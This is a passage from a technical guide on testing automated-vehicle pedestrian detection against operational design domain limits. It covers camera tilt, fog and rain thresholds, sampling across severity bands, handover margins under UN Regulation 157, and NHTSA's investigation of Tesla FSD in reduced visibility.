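| 1° | 1.92 and 1.78 m | 0.07 m |
| 3° | 2.08 and 1.65 m | 0.21 m |
| 10° | 2.83 and 1.29 m | 0.77 m |
| 30° | 23.1 and 0.61 m | 11 m |

At 3°, the system would steer until the lane looked centred and then drive about 0.2 m to one side. A car 1.8 m wide has 0.95 m of space on each side in this lane, so a developer might set the tolerance to allow that error. At 10°, the error would take up most of the space.

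At 30°, the calculated lane no longer resembles any real one. A network could still detect from the horizon and upright posts that the camera was leaning, but the vehicle would never need this ability.

A camera that points slightly left or right is a harder case than one that leans. A 1° error shifts the image sideways by about 21 pixels, and a car heading 1° away from the lane direction produces almost the same shift, but that car has to steer back. A single frame cannot show which case applies, so a relation that shifts the image and requires the same steering angle is reasonable only within the tolerance left after calibration.

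Rotating an image also leaves its corners empty, whereas a leaning camera would capture more of the scene there. A tester can avoid the empty corners by cropping the original and rotated images in the same way. For a 1920 by 1080 image, cropping removes about 8% of the width and height at a rotation of 3°, and 43% at 30°.

### At the resolution of the network

Developers often shrink the camera's image before passing it to a network, and lengths in pixels shrink with it. If the motorway function's network receives images of 960 by 540 pixels, the limits derived above become:

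| Cause | Physical value | Camera image | Network image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a 500 m curve | 2.5° per second for 10 ms | 0.5 px | 0.3 px |
| Pitching on bumps | 9.4° per second for 10 ms | 2 px | 1 px |
| Lens at 85 °C, 3 µm pixels | σ = 1.2 µm | 0.4 px | 0.2 px |
| Mounting error and swerve | 3° | 3° | 3° |
| Shade under a bridge | 4 stops | 4 stops | 4 stops |

The angle stays the same only if the width and height shrink by the same factor. Squeezing a wide image into a square changes the angles between lines and shrinks a horizontal blur more than a vertical one.

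The tester should apply blur and noise at the camera's resolution, then shrink the image. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves the random noise, as two more stops of light would. Noise added after shrinking would not be reduced in this way. Aher shrank the original 3840 by 2160 video to 1280 by 720 before applying the corruptions, so each pixel of blur in the released clips represents three in the camera's image.

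Some developers cut the image into tiles instead of shrinking it. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did this with HERIDAL, their other dataset, whose images are 4,000 pixels wide. They set the motion blur's length in proportion to the frame's width, so the strongest blur was 100 pixels long in HERIDAL and 16 pixels long in SARD, whose images are 640 pixels wide. Two of the detectors enlarged the SARD images to 1,024 pixels, which stretched the blur to about 26 pixels but enlarged the people by the same factor.

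The detectors still found between 33% and 48% of the people in SARD at this level and almost none in HERIDAL. Most people in both datasets are similar in size in pixels, so the blur in HERIDAL was several times longer relative to a person's size. The researchers recommend stating the image size and the typical target size with every such result.

For the motorway function, the target is the pedestrian at 72 m. If she is 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, she covers about 28 by 8 pixels in the camera's image and 14 by 4 in the network's. A turn at 20° per second would blur the camera's image horizontally by 4 pixels, or half her width. The motorway curve would blur it by half a pixel, or about a sixteenth of her width. Both proportions stay the same when the image shrinks.

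## How the declared limits are chosen

Developers set the severity of fog or rain from a limit declared in the ODD, such as the motorway function's MOR of 150 m or rainfall of 10 mm/h. They can base that limit on weather records for the intended routes, measurements of sensor performance, or rules and approval conditions. These sources can give quite different limits, and the choice affects how much developers can conclude from a good test result.

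### Percentiles of weather records

A developer can use weather records to estimate how much driving time a limit would rule out. The developer takes readings from a station near the route and keeps those from the hours when the vehicle would drive. The 1st percentile of visibility is the value that 1% of these readings fall below, which is roughly the 438th lowest of the about 43,800 hourly daylight readings in ten years. If the operator accepts that fog will stop the service in 1% of daylight hours, this value becomes the limit. For rain, the developer uses a high percentile instead.

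Suppose a station near the motorway produced this invented record:

| MOR | Share of daylight hours below it | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.2% | 9 |
| 100 m | 0.6% | 26 |
| 150 m | 1.0% | 44 |
| 400 m | 3.0% | 131 |
| 1,000 m | 6.0% | 263 |

The 150 m limit follows from the operator's 1% figure. Extending the ODD to 100 m would add only about 18 hours a year, and the developer might decide that those hours don't justify a better camera.

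Each limit adds to the time the service is stopped. If rain exceeds 10 mm/h in 0.2% of daylight hours and never coincides with the fog, the two limits together stop the service for 1.2% of daylight hours. The percentile also weights every hour equally, although traffic is uneven. If all the fog came in the morning rush, when the road carries twice its average daylight traffic, that 1% of hours would account for 2% of the driving.

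Global averages are of little use for setting these limits. Precipitation falls 11.0% of the time worldwide, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), but an ODD that excluded all rain and snow could lose far more or less time than that on a particular route.

### From the weather station to the road

Many long weather records come from airports, where the instruments stand on flat, open ground, but a motorway may cross valleys, rivers and hills. *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) cites a Japanese survey in which visibility in foggy weather was below 500 m for 80% of the time in mountainous areas but only 20% in urban ones. A percentile taken from a city airport's records could therefore badly underestimate the fog on a mountain road.

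Fog and rain can also be very local, so a weather station a few kilometres away may not record them. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists local fog banks and local heavy rain among the reasons a vehicle may fail to stay within its ODD.

A trip has to stay within the limit along the whole route, but a station measures only one point. Suppose a route has ten places where fog forms, and at each of them the MOR is below 150 m in 1% of hours. If fog always forms at all ten together, 1% of trips will meet it. If it forms at each place independently, the share of trips is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. One station's record is not enough to determine which case is closer to the truth. The developer could put temporary visibility sensors at a few of the foggiest places for a season, compare their readings with the station's hour by hour, and use the differences to correct the station's long record.

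### What the sensors can do

A percentile does not show whether the vehicle can drive safely at 150 m. To find that out, the developer has to measure how far away the sensors can detect an obstacle at each severity and compare this distance with the stopping distance.

The lidar analysis made this comparison by simulating a vehicle approaching a stationary car. In fog with a visibility of 50 m, the vehicle could stop in time for a black car at speeds up to 66 km/h on a dry road but only up to 33 km/h on a wet one. German law allows 50 km/h when visibility is below 50 m, so the legal speed would be safe for this lidar on a dry road but not on a wet one. The wet figure looks too low, because the researchers halved the braking deceleration, which should reduce the speed only to about 47 km/h, still below the legal speed.

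The same researchers argue that manufacturers switch their systems off too readily. Their example is an approved Level 3 car, which drives itself but needs a driver ready to take over. It does not offer automated driving at night, in the cold, or in any precipitation or fog. Their simulation suggests that lidar could support automated driving in towns and traffic jams in much of this weather if the road is dry. Two of them work for Valeo, which makes lidars, and a simulation of one sensor is weak evidence for extending an ODD. But the simulation shows that a manufacturer's limit can be stricter than the sensor requires.

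### Uncertainty in the limit itself

Even careful measurements do not produce one exact limit. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) explains why, using results from a test site at Cardington in England. Cameras, lidars and radars there, surrounded by weather instruments, viewed fixed targets in natural weather for about two years.

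An ODD describes the weather with very few numbers. In calculations using drop sizes measured across the UK, the loss of a 77 GHz radar signal at the same rainfall intensity varied widely around the value from Marshall and Palmer's formula. A limit in mm/h therefore corresponds to a range of radar performance. The Cardington site also adds a bias, because it lies on low, flat ground and never gets the kind of rain that forms over mountains.

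Small details of the scene also matter. On 20 October 2022, Cardington had torrential rain, then moderate rain, then fog overnight. Three identical lidar targets stood 16, 53 and 69 m from the sensor in practically the same weather. At times the signal from one target rose while another's fell and the third's did not change. Condensation on the targets or the sensor probably explains one of the drops. A developer with only one target could have drawn quite different conclusions depending on where it stood.

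The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory conclude that a developer has to consider the uncertainty in the vehicle's estimate of the current weather together with the uncertainty about the weather at which its sensors become inadequate. They think the second gets too little attention. Their discussion paper illustrates the idea with curves, but invented numbers make it easier to apply.

Suppose tests suggest that the motorway function's detector becomes inadequate at an MOR of 120 m, with a standard deviation of 15 m. The vehicle's own visibility estimate has a standard deviation of 10 m. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the limit that gives 95% confidence is

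120 + 1.645 · √(15² + 10²) ≈ 150 m

A perfect visibility sensor would lower this limit only to about 145 m. Knowing the detector's threshold exactly would lower the limit to 136 m, so the developer should pay for more tests before buying a better sensor.

### Removing unsafe parts from a wider domain

Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024), in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, combine sensor measurements with regulation. They begin with the operational domain, meaning all the surroundings and conditions a vehicle might meet, and remove the parts in which it would be unsafe. The developer works through these steps:

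1. Derive what the vehicle must be able to do from regulations, safety requirements and traffic rules.
2. Work out what the sensors must detect for the vehicle to do it.
3. Find out how conditions such as darkness or fog affect the sensors.
4. Where the sensors fall short, change them or remove those conditions from the ODD, then repeat the analysis.

Their example is an automated lane-keeping system under UN Regulation 157. The regulation permits speeds of up to 130 km/h, at which the system must detect what is ahead from at least 150 m away. The researchers measured the range of two sensor sets in the driving simulator CARLA.

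| Sensors | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

The camera alone does not meet the requirement at night, so Eichenseer and colleagues exclude night driving from the camera-only vehicle's ODD. With the lidar added, the vehicle also meets the requirement at night.

The developer could declare a lower speed limit for night driving instead of excluding it altogether, which may be more restrictive than necessary. The regulation requires less range at lower speeds, with a minimum of 46 m at 60 km/h, according to the text reproduced in Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses*. Under the braking assumptions used for the motorway function (1 s to react, then 5 m/s²), a range of 135 m is enough to stop from about 115 km/h. However, a simulated range would be weak support for either the lower limit or the exclusion.

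The 150 m in this example is a detection range, not an MOR. In fog at the limit, an object at the motorway function's stopping distance keeps 24% of its contrast. For an object 150 m away to keep the same percentage, the MOR would have to be about 310 m. A developer who copied the regulation's 150 m into the fog entry of an ODD would set the limit far too low.

Eichenseer and colleagues let manufacturers set the limits for fog and rain because manufacturers know their own sensors. The method therefore provides a procedure for these conditions but does not yet include numerical limits.

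### Approval conditions in words

Approvals seldom provide the number either. The permit list from California DMV (2026), the state's vehicle authority, gives weather limits only in words. Nuro may deploy its vehicles in "light rain" and "light to moderate fog". Mercedes-Benz may deploy its vehicles in sufficient weather conditions, which exclude heavy fog and snowstorms. When California DMV (2023) announced the Mercedes-Benz permit, it also excluded heavy rain and any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system. A tester cannot turn these phrases into a fog density without asking the manufacturer, which must identify the ODD in its application.

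In May 2023, the police authority of Fukui Prefecture, Japan, allowed a driverless cart to run on a path about 2 km long in the town of Eiheiji. Under Fukui Prefectural Public Safety Commission's *対象者許可票* (2023), the cart may not run at night, in dense fog, or in rain or snow so heavy that the cart cannot detect nearby pedestrians. The transport ministry (MLIT) had set the same condition for an earlier version with a remote operator, according to its *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可*.

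The condition is a sensible instruction to the operator of a cart with a top speed of 12 km/h, but it does not work as a test limit. If the cart misses a pedestrian in the rain, the developer can reply that the rain must have been too heavy and was therefore outside the ODD, so no miss caused by rain could count against the detector.

### The circularity argument

The Eiheiji condition is an extreme case of a more general objection to using the ODD as a test limit:

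1. The developer draws the limit where perception starts to fail.
2. Tests count failures only at severities inside the limit.
3. The tests therefore cannot reveal a serious failure.

Developers set the limits according to how safely the system performs. The University of York's guidance *Defining the operating environment* allows them to add restrictions if they cannot show that the vehicle is safe in the conditions first defined. A patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, describes evaluating a driving system over a range of conditions and basing the ODD on those where the risk stays bounded. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) refines the limits with decision trees trained on simulation runs.

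The second premise follows from the purpose of a permitted region. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) similarly required road-test miles to fall within the intended ODD, which the manufacturer identifies.

Tests inside the limit can still find faults, because the developer sets the limit using only a few quantities, such as MOR and rainfall, and a detector can fail in many other ways. It may generally work in fog with an MOR of 150 m but miss people in grey coats, or do badly when the camera is also tilted by 3°.

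A high pass rate inside the limit is no evidence that the limit is reasonable. Suppose the motorway function's detector misses 1% of pedestrians when the MOR is above 400 m and 20% when it is between 150 and 400 m. If the developer raises the limit from 150 to 400 m, the results no longer include the 20% miss rate, although the software has not changed.

The developer can set the limit from the needs of the service before anyone tests the detector. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* supports this order because it treats a defined ODD as the starting point for establishing what a system can really do. If the operator needs the vehicle to run at 150 m, the 20% result counts as a failed test, and the developer has to improve the detector or accept a smaller service than planned.

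This avoids circularity only if the requirement stays fixed. An operator can set a low requirement from the start, or lower it after seeing the results. Eichenseer and colleagues expressly allow the ODD to shrink when the sensors fall short, but their example is only partly circular because the required range of 150 m comes from a regulation, not from the camera's performance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that people use "ODD" for anything from the conditions they would ideally expect to those that engineers can actually specify. A developer should therefore record the intended limit and the final one separately, with the date and reason for each change.

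Checking a limit on different data from that used to set it can catch visibility bands that were accepted by luck. Suppose the developer accepts a band if the detector misses at most 5 of 100 pedestrians in it. A band with a true miss rate of 8% has about an 18% chance of passing. Among three adjacent bands like this, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. Testing an accepted band again on 100 new images would catch most of these errors, because a band with an 8% miss rate would again have only an 18% chance of passing, whereas reusing the old images would catch none because they would give the same result.

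Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, use separate data in a related way to set the limits of an ODD. They build the ODD from recorded operating conditions by placing a smooth bump around each one. A new condition lies inside the ODD if the combined height of the bumps there reaches a threshold. They choose in advance what share of genuine operating conditions the threshold may wrongly exclude, then set it using records that they did not use to place the bumps.

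Using separate data prevents a lucky sample from setting the limit, but it does not show that the limit is demanding enough. Records from the same collection also share its gaps, such as a lack of fog.

**Reporting the driving time removed.** With the invented weather record, raising the limit from 150 to 400 m removes another 2% of daylight hours, or 88 hours a year. If a developer reports this alongside the lower miss rate, readers can see what produced the improvement. The smaller ODD may still be the right choice. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) notes that a smaller ODD can reduce risk, but that extreme caution would compromise mobility.

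This reply deals best with the weaker conclusion because it includes the size of the ODD in the result. But it depends on a good weather record, and hours are an imperfect measure of value. Losing most mornings in November could make a commuter service useless, whereas 88 lost hours spread over the year would be a nuisance.

### Sampling inside the permitted region

Even with a sound limit, the tester has to decide how often to use each severity within it. The choice can change the result enormously. The same detector, with a miss rate of 1% above 400 m and 20% between 150 and 400 m, would get these averages:

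| How the tester chooses the fog | Share of images between 150 and 400 m | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| By how often each visibility occurs | 2% | 1.38% |
| MOR spread evenly from 150 to 3,000 m | 9% | 2.7% |
| Extinction coefficient spread evenly from 0 to 0.020 per metre | 62% | 12.9% |

The two even spreads differ because MOR is inversely proportional to fog density. Neither is based on the weather on the motorway, so neither average predicts how often the detector will miss someone there.

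Wiesbrock's *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes the same point with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% if those numbers are reversed, and 90.7% at the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs. Wiesbrock argues that the test set for a learned system has to represent the ODD statistically as well as cover it, which requires a probability for each combination of conditions. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) similarly describes a driving domain as a probability distribution over weather parameters.

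For the motorway function, the exposure-weighted average is

0.98 · 1% + 0.02 · 20% = 1.38%

This is the right figure for estimating how many pedestrians the detector will miss in a year, if encounters are equally common in all weather. But the detector would meet a 1.5% target even though it misses 20% of pedestrians near the fog limit, which is the relevant figure for someone standing on the hard shoulder in that fog. The 2% of hours near that limit account for 29% of all the misses.

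A representative sample also gives an imprecise estimate of the miss rate in the weak part. Of 1,000 images chosen by exposure, only about 20 would show fog between 150 and 400 m. If the detector missed 4 of the 20 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate there would run from about 6% to 44%. With 500 images from each band and 100 misses in the fog, the interval would narrow to roughly 17% to 24%. The tester could still calculate the overall miss rate of 1.38% by weighting the two results by exposure, with only slightly less precision than before. These intervals assume independent images, so 500 foggy versions of a few photographs would not be enough.

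Road tests have the same difficulty. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that California's new rules require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. If 2% of those miles were in fog near the limit, a company would have 1,000 miles of such driving. A company that tested mostly on clear days would have far fewer.

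Worst-case reporting gives the result for each severity band and judges the system by the poorest one. Here that is 20%, however much clear weather the test includes. But the worst result depends on how the tester divides the range. If the detector misses 10% at 400 m and 40% at 150 m, a narrow band at the limit will look much worse than the whole foggy range. Very narrow bands contain so few images that the worst result may be due to chance. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically in practice, so they should at least fix the bands before they see the results.

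The developer should set a maximum miss rate for every band and report the exposure-weighted average alongside the band results. The band results also remain useful when the vehicle moves to a new route. On a river valley route where 10% of the driving is in fog with visibility between 150 and 400 m, the same detector would miss 2.9% of pedestrians on average. A developer can calculate this from the two bands' miss rates and the new route's weather record, but not from the original average of 1.38% alone.

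## Testing beyond the declared limits

A tester who has made fog images at 400 m and 150 m visibility can easily make more at 100 m and 50 m. These extra images lie outside the motorway function's ODD, so the detector does not have to find anybody in them. They are still useful because fog can thicken before a driver has taken over, and the system has to detect that it has left its ODD.

### Pass or fail, inside or outside

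Each image gives one of four results:

| Detector | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pedestrian | Supports the claim that the function can drive in this fog | Suggests some reserve, but does not permit driving in this fog |
| Misses the pedestrian | Counts against the detector | Does not breach the detection requirement, but the system still has to notice that it is outside |

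Passing a test outside the ODD matters mainly to a developer who wants to widen the ODD. If the detector finds 97 of 100 pedestrians at an MOR of 100 m, the developer has a reason to study fog of that density further. But the result covers only the camera. Lidar loses more of its signal in the same fog, and the vehicle would also have to drive more slowly.

A tester learns more from a miss just outside the ODD than from one far outside it. At an MOR of 140 m, a pedestrian 72 m away keeps 21% of her contrast, compared with 24% at an MOR of 150 m. A detector that finds her reliably at 150 m and loses her at 140 m has almost no reserve, which a small error in the fog measurement could hide. At an MOR of 50 m she keeps about 1%, and even a very good detector would probably miss her.

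Recognising the exit from the ODD is a separate requirement from perception, and a system can meet one without the other. In thick fog, a well-designed vehicle may never detect a pedestrian but stop long before reaching her. Another vehicle may detect her at an MOR of 50 m and carry on at 80 km/h. It passes the perception test but breaches the requirement to end automated driving outside the ODD, and it will eventually fail to detect someone.

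### The relation at the limit

Once the severity passes the limit, a different metamorphic relation applies. For the motorway function, the two relations are:

- **MOR of 150 m or more:** the detector finds the same pedestrians in both images, and the function keeps driving.
- **MOR below 150 m:** the function recognises that it has left the ODD, then slows down, asks the driver to take over or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

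The second relation follows from PAS 1883:2020, in which Khastgir requires an automated driving system to monitor itself and the ODD attributes while it drives. The requirement includes performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the minimal risk condition. According to a note, the system may instead switch to a degraded mode, or request a takeover if it relies on a driver as its fallback. It may do any of these when a change is imminent, without waiting to cross the limit.

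The document excludes detailed monitoring requirements from its scope, so the developer has to specify how accurately and how quickly a system must recognise the change. During trials, a safety operator or dispatcher may monitor conditions instead of the vehicle. The tester then has to show that person the foggy sequence and time the response.

The relation also needs tolerance near the limit. If the ODD monitor's visibility estimate has a standard deviation of 10 m, as in the earlier example, it will fall below the 150 m limit about 16% of the time when the true MOR is 160 m. The tester could accept either an exit or continued driving between 134 and 166 m, require an exit below that range, and require continued driving above it. Without the requirement to continue driving, a monitor that always reported an exit would pass every test.

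Under another relation, if the monitor reports an exit at one fog density, it should also report one for the same scene in any thicker fog. A tester can check this without measuring visibility, even on images of unknown MOR from a generative model, as long as the second image clearly has more fog than the first.

Single images are enough to check what the monitor recognises. Slowing down and handing over control take several seconds, so testing them requires a sequence in which the fog thickens. It also requires a simulator or a test track, because braking changes what the camera records next.

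### The handover margin

Perception has to keep working until someone else is in control or the vehicle has stopped. Under UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least 10 s after the request before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre, except in a severe failure.

At 80 km/h, the motorway vehicle covers 222 m in 10 s. Suppose it enters a fog bank and the MOR falls from 150 m to 80 m over that distance. The extinction coefficient β then rises from 0.020 to 0.037 per metre, and the contrast of a pedestrian 72 m away falls from 24% to 7%. A test series that stops at an MOR of 150 m would not cover this fog, although the vehicle's software is still driving in it.

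The monitor's error and reaction time widen the margin. In the table below, the monitor reads 16 m too high, an error that about one reading in twenty would exceed. It takes 2 s to issue the request, and the fog keeps thickening at the same rate per metre of road.

| Moment | Distance past the limit | True MOR | β per metre | Transmission at 72 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle crosses the limit | 0 m | 150 m | 0.020 | 0.24 |
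| Monitor's reading falls to 150 m | 51 m | 134 m | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| System requests a takeover | 95 m | 120 m | 0.025 | 0.17 |
| Driver takes control 10 s later | 317 m | 50 m | 0.060 | 0.01 |

The tester should therefore continue the fog series to an MOR of about 50 m. If the driver never responds, the vehicle has to stop by itself. Braking at a gentle 2 m/s² takes another 11 s and 123 m, so the vehicle stops about 440 m past its limit.

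A longer averaging time would reduce the monitor's error but increase its delay. The researchers who measured fog in the Ingolstadt test hall recommended averaging over at least 30 s. On the motorway, the vehicle would travel 667 m in that time and could be deep in the fog bank before the average fell below 150 m.

The developer could instead have the system request a takeover earlier. With the same error and delay, a request triggered by a reading of 250 m would put the driver in control by the time the true MOR reached 150 m. The function would be available less often, because it would also hand over in fog that never becomes thick enough to fall outside the ODD. In the invented weather record, fog would then stop the service for between 1% and 3% of daylight hours, instead of 1%.

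The vehicle can also slow down as soon as it makes the request. Braking evenly from 80 to 40 km/h over the 10 s requires a deceleration of only about 1.1 m/s². The vehicle then travels 167 m instead of 222 m, so it is in thinner fog when the driver takes over, with an MOR of about 67 m. Its stopping distance at 40 km/h is only 23 m. The perception requirement in the margin should therefore be to find a pedestrian at the stopping distance for the vehicle's current speed, since requiring detection at 72 m throughout would be unreasonable.

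Faster vehicles need a longer margin. Regulation No. 157 has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 4 January 2023, according to the GlobalAutoRegs database entry *UN R157*. At that speed, a car covers 361 m in 10 s. The regulation requires manufacturers to plan for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for instance by having the system slow down or hand back control when visibility is too low. But it sets no minimum MOR, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify the threshold.

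A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems is coming. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Regulation No. 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of every size class, as well as some light vehicles. It includes common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

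The new regulation relies on a safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. For a vehicle with a visibility limit, a convincing case would have to cover the seconds after the vehicle crosses it. The forum amended the fallback requirements shortly before adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Developers who planned their handover tests around the April draft should check them against the final text.

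### Confidence in thick fog

An ODD monitor needs a way to recognise poor visibility. The simplest would be to use the perception software's own confidence, if that confidence fell whenever visibility became too poor for the software to work reliably. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured whether this happens in five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

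The experiment used 1,000 photographs containing vehicles or other outdoor objects. A neural network estimated the distances in them, and fog was added at eight visibilities from 250 m down to 1.95 m. A red box marked one object in each photograph, and the model had to choose its name from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Accuracy was midway between its clear-air value and 25% at a visibility of 12.1 to 15.9 m, depending on the model. At 1.95 m, four of the models were no better than chance, yet they still assigned an average probability of 0.68 to 0.84 to the answers they chose. When asked for their confidence as a number, these models gave averages between 61% and 100%. Visibility had to fall to at least 6.2 times lower than at the accuracy midpoint before their confidence made a comparable drop. The fifth model was underconfident even on clear images, but its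 internal confidence followed its accuracy.

The models did better when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". They then began to abstain slightly before their accuracy collapsed, and abstentions reached the halfway point at visibilities 15% to 62% higher than the fall in accuracy did. When the extra option was "I don't know" instead, one model's abstentions lagged behind its errors, and visibility had to fall by about another third before it abstained half the time.

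High confidence in a detector's output does not show that the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, so a developer should test a confidence-based monitor in fog before relying on it. A separate estimate of visibility, from the camera image or a dedicated sensor, is a safer basis for deciding whether the vehicle has left the domain. A "cannot tell" output could serve as a second warning.

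Fauzan and Surya define visibility with the 2% contrast threshold, so their 250 m corresponds to an MOR of about 191 m, and their next level, 125 m, to about 96 m. Only the thinnest fog lies inside the motorway function's ODD. Fauzan and Surya did not verify the scale of the estimated distances. An error in that scale would change all the visibilities by the same factor but would not change the figure of 6.2.

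The models did not fail until the fog was much thicker than the motorway limit, partly because the scenes were close to the camera. The median distance was 13.8 m, and an object that far away keeps only 1% to 3% of its contrast at the halfway visibilities. A pedestrian 72 m away would lose as much contrast at an MOR of about 48 to 64 m, which the vehicle could encounter during a slow handover. The models might miss her in even thinner fog, because she fills about 0.01% of the motorway camera's image, whereas the marked objects filled at least 3% of the picture.

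The experiment also converts ImageNet-C's five fog levels to visibilities of only 55 to 110 m, or an MOR of roughly 42 to 84 m. All five levels are therefore outside the motorway function's ODD, even though they reduced the models' accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. Testing only at these levels would miss both the fog in which the function is meant to drive and the point at which these models fail without detecting the failure. The conversion is approximate because ImageNet-C adds the same haze to near and distant objects.

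### Slowing down at the boundary

*Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles* (Guo, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares the usual responses when a vehicle reaches the boundary of its ODD. Handing control to a passenger may fail because the passenger is unable or unwilling to take over, and future vehicles may not have a driver's seat. Pulling over can disrupt traffic and lead to rear-end collisions. Guo prefers slowing down, provided that the system calculates by how much. Guo also cites an estimate that errors in perception and positioning account for about 52% of the events in which an automated vehicle needs a fallback.

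Guo considers a vehicle to be inside its ODD if it can brake within the distance at which it detects an obstacle. To apply this test, Guo simulated driving scenes with rain, fog, darkness and wet ground, and measured how far away object detectors could recognise obstacles. A second simulation gave the braking distance for different speeds, slopes and levels of grip. Guo then trained a speed controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding higher speeds and penalising collisions.

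For the motorway vehicle, with its 1 s reaction time, a detection distance of 60 m would allow these speeds:

| Road | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Level, good grip | 5 m/s² | 72 km/h |
| 5% downhill, good grip | 4.5 m/s² | 69 km/h |
| Level, slippery | 3 m/s² | 58 km/h |

A system that always slowed to 65 km/h in fog would drive too fast on the slippery road and slower than necessary on the others.

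Using the average detection distance in this calculation is unsafe because, if the average is 60 m, the software will detect roughly half of the pedestrians only when they are closer. With a standard deviation of 10 m, it would detect 95% of them from at least 44 m away, and the limit on a level road with good grip would be 60 km/h. Guo also evaluated the variance of the detection distance and the rate of false detections. A controller needs both measures, and if it reacts to many false detections, it may brake for no reason in front of other traffic.

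Guo's test also changes what the ODD means. If a vehicle is inside its ODD whenever it can stop in time, even one with a poor detector stays inside at a low enough speed, which brings back the problem of circular limits. The motorway function's declared limit is an MOR of 150 m at any speed, so a vehicle that slows to 40 km/h in thicker fog is safer but still outside its ODD. The developer could declare a speed limit for each range of visibility. The vehicle could then continue slowly in some of this fog, and the tester would have to count missed pedestrians there against the detector. Slow traffic on a motorway can be dangerous, so the declaration would also need a minimum speed below which the vehicle must leave the motorway.

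### Driver assistance in reduced visibility

The motorway function is meant to stop automated driving at its limit, but some systems stay available in conditions they may not handle. One example, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is under investigation. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, and the driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene at all times. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced software to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor, which is a kind of ODD monitor.

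The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found further crashes in Tesla's records in which FSD failed to monitor similar conditions adequately and also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

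Tesla began developing an update to the monitoring software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. A crash rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because nobody has published how far FSD drives in fog or glare, and the agency believes gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other cases.

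On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that does not amount to finding a defect. NHTSA (2026) also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related. In July it sent Tesla a list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), several of which ask for the same quantities as the handover margin:

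- the time between the first appearance of fog or glare and the system's recognition of it
- the time between recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the time between an alert and disengagement
- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare

For conditions that vary in severity, NHTSA asks Tesla for the physical values behind its answers, such as visibility range or fog density. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A correct exit decision does little good if the driver does not notice the alert. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

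The analysis was apparently still open in October and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article also reports a crash on 13 October whose driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed, so this crash does not belong with the nine.

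Results for FSD are also hard to classify because its limits are unclear. The letter quotes Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If this were an ODD declaration, no fog would be outside the ODD and every missed vehicle would count against the system. But a social media post is not a declaration, and NHTSA asks Tesla whether the claim matches what the system can do. A tester would need a visibility limit from Tesla before classifying the results.

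Khastgir takes the stricter view that drivers should not be able to switch on an assistance feature when the ODD conditions are not met. This advice appears in a note to a document written mainly for more highly automated systems, so it is not a binding rule for FSD. A tester can still apply it simply, by trying to activate the feature in fog beyond the limit and checking that it stays off. The advice does not cover fog that thickens after activation, when the system needs to give a timely alert.

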